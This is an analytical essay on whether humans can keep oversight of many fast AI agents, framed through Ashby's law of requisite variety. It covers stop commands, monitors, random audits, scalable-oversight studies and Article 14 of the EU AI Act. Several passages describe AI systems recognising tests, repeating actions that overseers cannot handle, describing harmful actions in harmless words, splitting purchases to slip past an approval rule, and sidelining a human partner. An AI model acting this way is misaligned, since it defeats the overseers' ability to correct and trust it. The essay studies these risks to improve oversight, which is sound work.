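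A better interface might not help much. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through a brain implant with a huge number of channels may eventually approach the rate of a phone call. The implant could transmit faster, but the person would still have to decide what to say. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* cautions that the existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies and fixed interfaces, so they do not show what a different interface would allow.

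A stronger objection to the calculation is that overseers don't have to make every decision separately. An overseer who spends a minute typing a rule sends about 600 bits, and all 30,000 agents can then apply it for months. The agents get the rest of the information they need from their own surroundings, as Ashby's thermostat does.

People might need to send only a fixed amount of information in total. If describing what they want from an AI system took a billion bits, one person sending 10 bits a second would need about three years without sleep, while a thousand people sharing the work would need about 28 hours. Nobody knows the real number, but a finite description would not have to grow with the system's speed.

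Defenders of the argument can answer that no description stays adequate. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that norms, beliefs and knowledge drift, so a social system with enough variety today may not have enough tomorrow. We then need to compare how fast the rules need revision with how fast an overseer can revise them. One overseer can easily keep up with 600 bits of revision a day, but may fall behind again if every new rule creates a thousand exceptions.

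### Which differences need different responses

The figure of 3,000 overseers assumes that both answers to every decision matter and that nobody can deal with many decisions at once. A scenario from Telukunta and colleagues shows that this can be far from true. An agent that sorts computer faults mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and records this in a memory that other agents share. Those agents respond by locking accounts and cutting off devices, and this one error sends thousands of alerts to the human staff.

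Suppose one wrong entry causes 5,000 alerts. A single decision to correct the entry and reverse its effects would deal with them all. If each alert could instead be genuine or false independently of the others, the staff would face 5,000 bits of variety.

The scenario also supports the argument. Each alert looks plausible by itself, so staff who don't know about the shared cause will probably treat them as thousands of separate cases. Needing only a few responses helps only if someone recognizes that one of them is enough.

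As the previous section explained, such counts depend on which outcome people care about. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can remain in control without directing an AI system's every action. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock to another field without directing each sheep. If people want a reliable food supply and functioning hospitals, they don't need to respond to most differences in how AI systems pursue those goals.

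Under the same definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. The paper's examples are courts that receive fabricated evidence and journals that receive masses of AI-generated papers. Such material takes little effort to produce and a lot to check. A court cannot dismiss a thousand pieces of evidence with one response if some of them are genuine, so the fourth premise is often true here. The disturbances may come from ordinary AI systems that people can easily switch off, as long as they can find out who is running them.

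### A command to stop

One response could in principle be enough for every disturbance. Suppose a command to stop an AI system is safe whatever the system is doing:

| What the system is doing | Let it continue | Stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Something useful | Benefit | Neither benefit nor harm |
| Something harmful | Harm | Neither benefit nor harm |

The second column has the same entry no matter how many rows we add to the table. This is buffering in Ashby's sense, and an overseer who stops everything needs no information. The law is therefore compatible with a person who can safely stop a system of any capability.

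But people build AI systems for their benefits, so they want to stop a system only when it is doing harm. To do that, the overseer has to know which row applies. An overseer who stops half of all actions at random prevents about half the harm and loses about half the benefit.

Knowing when to stop may take very little information if harm is rare. The table gives the minimum for 30,000 agents that each take one action a second, independently of each other, if the overseers make no mistakes and each processes 10 bits a second:

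| Share of actions that do harm | Bits per action | Bits per second | Overseers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 2,424 | 243 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000021 | 0.64 | 1 |

In the last case, the agents do something harmful about every 33 seconds. One person could stop each harmful action if an alarm identified it, but could not examine 30,000 actions a second to find it. A device has to do that, and if it misses a harmful action, the overseer never learns of it. A defender of the argument can therefore say that the difficulty has only moved from the agents to the device that monitors them.

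The command also has to work. A stop button that an AI system can disable is as useless as the indicator lamp on the jammed water bath. Telukunta and colleagues require that interventions, such as withdrawing an agent's tools or shutting it down, be able to return it to safety from any state it can reach. They also recommend quarterly drills in which staff use the stop switches and record how long they take.

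Timing matters because some harm grows until somebody stops it. If the number of computers infected by a program doubles every minute, a delay of ten minutes multiplies it by 1,024. The overseer still needs only one response, but the row may no longer contain an acceptable outcome by the time the overseer responds. Stopping the program that released the infection also doesn't remove the infection from the computers that already have it.

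Stopping an agent immediately is sometimes unsafe. An agent that controls a chemical plant may have to cool a reactor before shutting down, and one moving a hospital's records may leave half of them unreadable if it stops at the wrong moment. Designers can provide a separate shutdown procedure for each case, but this adds to the number of possible responses, and somebody has to select the right one. If designers let the system choose the procedure, the overseer depends on the system to stop safely.

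People may avoid using a working stop command because stopping disrupts their work. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches every harmful action but also raises a false alarm for one harmless action in 100. Then about ten of every eleven alarms are false, and a manager who loses an hour's work at each alarm may start to ignore them. Defenders of the argument can add that the pressure not to stop grows as people come to depend on AI systems, because a stop that once delayed a report may later close a factory. This is a serious objection to relying on a stop command, but it concerns losses and incentives, which are not part of Ashby's theorem.

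### Variety, capability and computation

An overseer has to judge what a system is doing to know when to stop it. Variety and capability are different things, but the argument assumes that more capable systems are harder to judge because they are more varied. A generator of random digits has enormous variety but cannot achieve anything. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, a beginner who picks at random has 4.9 bits of variety, while a strong program that always plays the same best move has zero.

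A program's opponent may still be unable to predict its moves. Suppose a novice plays against the program from a position that perfect play would draw. The novice has enough information about the program's moves, because the whole board is visible, and enough responses, because each move has a reply that would save the game. The novice will still almost certainly lose, because they cannot work out which reply is good.

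Shannon's measures do not account for the work of calculation. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. Once we know the number, its prime factors have zero entropy, because only one pair is possible. But finding them by hand takes a while, and for numbers with many hundreds of digits it may be practically impossible. In the entropy form of the law, an overseer who has all the relevant data counts as fully informed, even if drawing the right conclusion would take a century.

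Ashby's law cannot show that a weaker judge is unable to check a stronger system. People who could never have found the factors of 8,051 can confirm them by multiplying 83 by 97. Similarly, when an AI system finds a fault in a program, a programmer may be able to confirm it by running the command that triggers it.

The law does not guarantee that checking is possible, either. If the AI system instead reports that a program contains no faults, no single command can confirm this, and the programmer may have to repeat most of the work. Whether a weaker judge can check a claim depends on the kind of claim and the evidence that comes with it.

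Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that capability can add disturbances as well as make existing ones harder to judge. Telukunta and colleagues point out that agents can take actions their designers never specified or intended. An overseer's list of dangers may therefore be incomplete, and a more capable system is likely to find more of the dangers it omits.

Checking also takes time, even when it is easier than doing the work. Suppose each of the 30,000 agents produces one piece of work an hour, and a person can check a piece in six minutes. One person then checks ten pieces an hour, and the company again needs 3,000 people. If the agents become ten times faster, it needs 30,000. The computation required for checking therefore sets a separate limit on unaided oversight, which may take effect long before the overseers reach the limit on how much information they can handle.

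### Systems that share the overseers' goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* distinguishes between what a controlling system can do and what it will do. The distinction is equally useful for the system that people want to control. Suppose an agent can issue 1,024 different commands. If we prepare for all of them and treat them as equally likely, the agent's variety is 10 bits per command. If it issues the same command 99% of the time and chooses equally among the others the rest of the time, the entropy is 0.18 bits per command.

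A system's behavior depends partly on its goals. The paper's example is a delivery company whose drivers decide how to drive and unload. The company loses nothing from their freedom as long as they want to deliver the parcels on time. Their choices deal with traffic and closed roads, so most of their variety belongs to the regulator. A driver who wants to steal the parcels has the same abilities but uses them to create disturbances.

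An AI system that shares its overseers' goals would likewise add to their variety, and a more capable one would add more. The argument's first premise, that the system's actions are disturbances, would then be mostly false. The paper also points out that rules that enforce alignment usually limit what a system can do. For example, a fixed route prevents a driver from stealing parcels from another street, but also from avoiding a traffic jam.

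*The Queen's Dilemma* gives a reason to worry even about aligned systems. In a game of chess, an AI plays White against a human and another AI, who play Black together. Before each of Black's turns, the human rolls a die. On a six, the human may move the queen or pass. On any other number, the AI partner moves any piece it chooses. The die represents how much faster AI systems can act.

A queen has at most 27 moves, so with the option to pass, the human has at most 28 choices, or 4.8 bits. Because the human gets only one turn in six, the average is at most 0.8 bits per turn. If the human has told the AI partner to put winning above everything else, the partner may box in the queen to prevent bad moves. The human can then only pass, which is zero bits, although the rules have not changed and both players still want to win.

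A commenter replied that this partner is not really aligned, because the human evidently wants some control over the game as well as victory. A fully aligned partner would accept a somewhat lower chance of winning to leave the human that control. If "winning" included the human's wish to take part, the human would have no reason to object to a partner that cared only about winning. On this view, the dilemma comes from a badly specified goal.

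The post's argument still applies to systems whose goals are close to their overseers' but don't match them exactly, so people have to find out whether a system's goals match or are only close. Choosing one aligned system from 1,000 candidates takes only about 10 bits of selection, but the overseers need a way to identify it. A system that behaves well in every test might share its overseers' goals, or it might have learned to recognize the tests.

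### Systems that adapt to their overseers

A system that adapts to its overseers can switch from its usual behavior to anything else it is capable of. Oversight designed for 0.18 bits per command would then be inadequate in the example with 1,024 commands. This is a good reason to prepare for the peak, as Telukunta and colleagues recommend.

Ashby's counting theorem holds however D chooses its moves. If every row of the table contains an acceptable outcome, and R can see the row in time and knows the right reply, R succeeds whether D is a hostile opponent or a natural disturbance such as the weather. An adaptive system therefore gains an advantage only if one of these conditions fails. Suppose overseers have a good response to 999 of 1,000 possible actions. If the actions are equally likely and occur at random, the overseers fail once in 1,000 times on average. If the system finds the action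 they cannot handle and repeats it, they fail every time.

The system may also influence what the overseers see. If they read only its reports, and it describes harmful and harmless actions in the same words, they cannot use the reports to distinguish the two. Their responses then cannot depend on whether an action is harmful, no matter how many responses they have available or how quickly they read. Independent measurements would help if the system cannot alter them.

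Overseers can in turn make themselves harder to predict. If they inspect every tenth action, a system that knows the schedule can confine its harmful actions to the other nine. Inspecting a random tenth instead gives them a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30 harmful actions. In the entropy form of Ashby's law, randomness in the regulator's responses raises H(R|D) and makes the bound worse. The formula leaves out the benefit of randomness against an opponent that learns the schedule, because it does not include the effect of the regulator's behaviour on future disturbances.

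Random inspection works less well against a system that needs to do harm only once, because a single harmful act has a 90% chance of escaping notice. Defenders of the argument can fairly say that a more capable system will be better at finding opportunities for such an act. But this conclusion comes from comparing the skill of two players who respond to each other, and the number of responses each player has is only part of that comparison.

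The commenter on *The Queen's Dilemma* described how a human whose AI partner gives them too little say could use such a contest by threatening to play worse moves on purpose. The partner then has to either offer the human some control or make the queen useless, which would put their side at a disadvantage because White still has a queen. The threat stops working once the partner is strong enough to win without a queen.

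## Ways to extend human oversight and what has been measured

When overseers cannot examine everything AI systems do, they have four main options. They can narrow what the systems may do, set goals and limits in advance, review only part of the work, or have other AI systems summarize, criticize or judge it. In Beer's terms, narrowing and partial review are attenuators, goals set in advance are amplifiers, and the other AI systems can be either.

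Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which prevents failures before or during a system's operation, from oversight, which mostly detects and repairs them afterwards. They point out that oversight can prevent a failure only if it leads to some form of control.

### Narrowing what a system may do

Suppose a company has an AI agent that emails documents to customers. If the agent can send any of 1,000 files to any of 10,000 addresses, it has ten million possible combinations, or 23.3 bits. If the company restricts it to 50 files and 20 addresses, only 1,000 combinations remain, or about 10 bits, and nobody has to watch for the rest because the agent cannot send them.

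The restriction makes the agent less useful, because a customer who is not on the list gets no document even when sending one would have been right. It also does not limit what the emails say, so the agent can still write something false to a permitted address.

Narrowing works best when engineers know in advance everything that matters. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injector pumps, which work too fast for any person to supervise. Engineers define strict limits for the pumps and enforce them automatically. Engineers can do without human supervision altogether only if they have a formal description of the system and of every situation in which the limits must hold. Manheim and Homewood argue that nobody can yet design such controls for a system whose surroundings change or whose range of actions is open, as is true of most general-purpose agents.

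### Setting goals and limits in advance

One rule can replace many decisions, as in Ashby's thermostat example. Suppose a purchasing agent makes 2,000 purchases a month, and its manager tells it to buy anything under €500 and ask about the rest. If 40 purchases cost €500 or more, the manager decides on those 40, and the agent decides on the other 1,960 using information the manager never sees.

The rule has to express what the manager cares about. If the agent needs a machine that costs €1,200, it might order three parts at €400 each, and every order would comply. The manager wanted to approve large expenses, but the rule covers only single purchases. Manheim and Homewood conclude that people have to keep supervising a system whenever nobody can define its limits completely.

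Manheim and Homewood describe people whose job is to approve decisions a computer has already made, which gives the process only "a veneer of human oversight". Under Ashby's law, someone who can only approve has one possible response, which is zero bits of variety, so they cannot reduce the variety of outcomes, however much they know.

### Reviewing part of the work

Programmers normally submit each change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it takes effect. The review software records who reviewed what, so researchers can measure how review changes when AI increases the amount of code.

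*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

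The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If we apply these shares to the growth in volume, every 100 pull requests at the start become the following:

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
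| With human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a human reviewer's comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| With automated review | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the number of changes that went through without human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may have read the code carefully before approving it without comment, but if a reviewer approves everything, the approvals carry no information about the code.

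The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not increase, and developers were not unusually likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that these measures do not capture undiscovered defects or code that will be hard to maintain. The study covers one company that gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools, and its figures on review only describe a trend.

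Partial review works better if people look where mistakes are most likely. Reviewers did nearly the opposite in the open-source projects that *On Autopilot* (2026) studied. Most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members.

Selecting what to review is also hard for experts. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of three experts to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. They often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as learning the system's strengths and weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases.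 Checking only borderline cases, however, would miss a completely wrong answer that gets full marks. The study explored what overseers want rather than how many errors they catch.

Overseers can also sample people's understanding of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors select pieces of research at AI companies and question the people responsible, who must answer without AI assistance. If nobody on the team understands an important part, the team would have to stop work on that part and on any release that depends on it until somebody does. The auditors would treat hundreds of code changes with a common purpose as a single contribution, which would greatly reduce the number of items to sample.

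Ten random audits have an 89% chance of finding at least one contribution that nobody understands if such contributions make up 20% of a company's total, but only an 18% chance if they make up 2%. Audits may also influence work the auditors never see. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully, and they expect audits to have a similar effect on AI researchers.

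### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the number of machines one person can supervise, which they call the fan-out. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, proposed

FO = AT/IT,

where the activity time AT is how long a robot works effectively after an instruction, and the interaction time IT is how long the person needs to deal with it. If an AI agent works for 30 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can supervise 30/2 = 15 agents. Better machines raise the fan-out by asking less often, and better interfaces raise it by making each interaction shorter.

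The person also has to notice which machine needs help, recall what it was doing and work out a solution. Olsen and Wood expected interactions to take longer as the number of machines grows. Suppose each agent adds 0.1 minutes to every interaction. With N agents, an interaction takes 2 + 0.1N minutes, and the person is fully occupied when

N(2 + 0.1N) = 30,

which gives N = 10 instead of 15. If the agents then learn to work for 60 minutes at a time, the simple formula gives 30 agents, but the person can supervise only 16.

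These numbers are far below the 30,000 agents in the previous section's example. Even at 2 minutes per interaction, one person could supervise that many only if each agent worked for 60,000 minutes, or about six weeks day and night, before it needed attention.

Measured fan-outs are also small. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found that adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns in a simulated search task. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for search-and-rescue robots that could plan and 1.66 for those that could not.

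Fan-out can be higher for drones. In pilot tests for *FleetScape* (2026), each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. About half of these interactions were take-offs, which took 5 seconds. The others were route changes, which took about 51 seconds, and periods of manual control, which took about 38. The average interaction therefore lasted 21.5 to 28 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 9 to 12 drones per operator.

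An operator's average workload doesn't show how often several machines need help at once. Based on tests with a single robot, *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. At 30.8%, each robot needs help about 3% of the time. If the robots get stuck independently, two or more need help at the same moment about 4% of the time. But a power cut or a faulty software update could stop all ten at once. Simultaneous requests are tolerable if the robots wait safely, but an AI agent may keep acting while its overseer is busy with another one.

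The formula also leaves out whether the machines are doing the right thing. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a robot that moves quickly towards its target but into a dead end. Users who do not trust a robot intervene sooner, which lowers the fan-out, and users who trust it too much may notice the dead end too late. The formula gives an unlimited fan-out to an agent that never asks for help, even if it often needs help. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) calls the older fan-out models overly optimistic, partly because they do not separate what a robot can do from how people behave towards it.

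### Assistants that summarize, criticize or judge

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 steps and a second system summarizes them in 20 lines. The overseer can read the whole summary but can respond only to the differences it preserves. The summary is therefore an attenuator, and it works only if the second system can identify which differences matter.

A critic that points out a suspicious step amplifies the overseer's ability to choose the right response, provided the overseer can check the criticism. A judge amplifies it more because it makes decisions the overseer never sees, but the overseer has to trust its decisions in cases nobody checks.

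People who use AI may also become worse at checking its work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors, and were not significantly more efficient on average. Bodkin and colleagues also cite Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), who found that people who relied on a language model to write essays remembered less and were less mentally engaged. These studies of learning and writing are only indirect evidence about professional overseers, but they suggest that an assistant can weaken the skill people need to notice its mistakes.

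Assistants that monitor other systems also depend on the evidence those systems leave. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had lower monitorability, meaning monitors have more trouble judging its behaviour from that evidence.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how well a weaker language model can oversee a stronger one. In each of four games, a model called Houdini tried to get something past another model, called the Guard, which tried to detect or stop it. The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, a system from chess in which a player who is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. They rated skill at each game separately from general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots.

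In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge chose between them. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at persuading them. This suggests that a good judge may remain useful even against very persuasive debaters. On another set of questions, capability made little difference to how well judges or debaters did.

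Engels and colleagues then used the fitted scores to estimate how often oversight succeeds when the overseer's general ability is 400 points lower:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

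Debate's success rate seems by far the best, but a judge could be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin. If the two answers are equally likely and the judge makes both kinds of error equally often, a success rate of 51.7% gives less than a thousandth of a bit of information about the right answer. The success rate falls towards 50% as the gap between the judge and the model being judged grows. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes similar results from a 2024 study in which weak models' oversight of strong ones worked in some settings but failed when the gap was too large.

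All the players in these four games were models, so the results do not show how well a human judge would do. The tasks were also artificial. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were more likely to write hidden faults that worked, but their faults were no harder to find. Engels and colleagues note that real attacks are more complex than the ones in their test and can be spread over many files.

### Who oversees the assistants?

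An assistant that extends people's oversight can make mistakes or work against them, so somebody has to oversee it too. A second assistant could check the first, but then somebody would have to oversee the second.

One way to extend oversight is to build up trust in stages, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. People use a model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one, and once they trust the stronger model, they use it to oversee the next. No overseer ever has to supervise a much stronger system, but the method works only if every stage succeeds.

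We can calculate the tradeoff with a simple version of their model, in which skill at the oversight game grows at the same rate as general ability for both sides. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, and an overseer has an advantage of A points over a system of equal ability. With n equal stages, the overseer's net advantage at each stage is A − 800/n. The Elo formula gives the chance of success at each stage, and multiplying the chances gives the overall result:

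| Stages | A = 0 | A = 400 | A = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 76% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 96% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 96% |

Adding stages of oversight helps a lot when overseeing is easier than escaping oversight. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, each extra stage makes success less likely. With an advantage of 400 points, four stages work best, but the process still fails two times out of three.

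Multiplying the chances assumes that the stages are independent. Engels and colleagues warn that real stages may depend on each other in ways that make errors grow or shrink. If an overseer approves a model with a hidden flaw, that model becomes the next overseer and may approve other models with the same flaw. But a later overseer might catch an earlier one's mistake, if people allow it to reopen old decisions.

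Shared errors also limit how much a second monitor can help. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If they have the same training and miss the same actions, both still miss 10%. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot and the rest are independent, both miss about 5.3%, and adding more monitors with that blind spot cannot reduce this below 5%. Adding a different kind of check, such as a fixed spending limit or a human inspection, may therefore help more than adding another similar model.

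People can test an assistant on cases whose answers they already know, or require it to supply evidence they can check. Such evidence can end the regress for some tasks, because people then rely on it instead of on the assistant. Tests do not catch mistakes that nobody thought to test for, and some claims cannot be proved by any short piece of evidence.

Even a small chance of failure matters if people repeat the process often. Suppose they use it to approve a new model every three months, and a single failure means a permanent loss of control. If each approval has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that they are still in control falls to 50% after about 17 years. With a 10% chance of failure, this takes about 20 months.

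### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law already requires human oversight of some AI systems, although the duty does not apply yet. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024), providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the risks and circumstances, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capabilities and limitations well enough to notice when something goes wrong
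- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

When a system identifies people by their biometric data from a distance, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

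These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

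The requirements resemble Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for an effective overseer, as Faas and colleagues summarize them. The overseer must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognize the risks, control their own actions, and want to do the job properly. Design can support all four conditions, but adding a stop button does not give a tired reviewer more time or motivation.

Manheim and Homewood object that the Act treats human oversight as effective without providing evidence or clearly defining what it requires. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act does not clearly specify how much overseers must understand. Article 14 also does not limit how many decisions one person may oversee, so a company could give its staff every power on the list and still leave them only 15 seconds for each decision.
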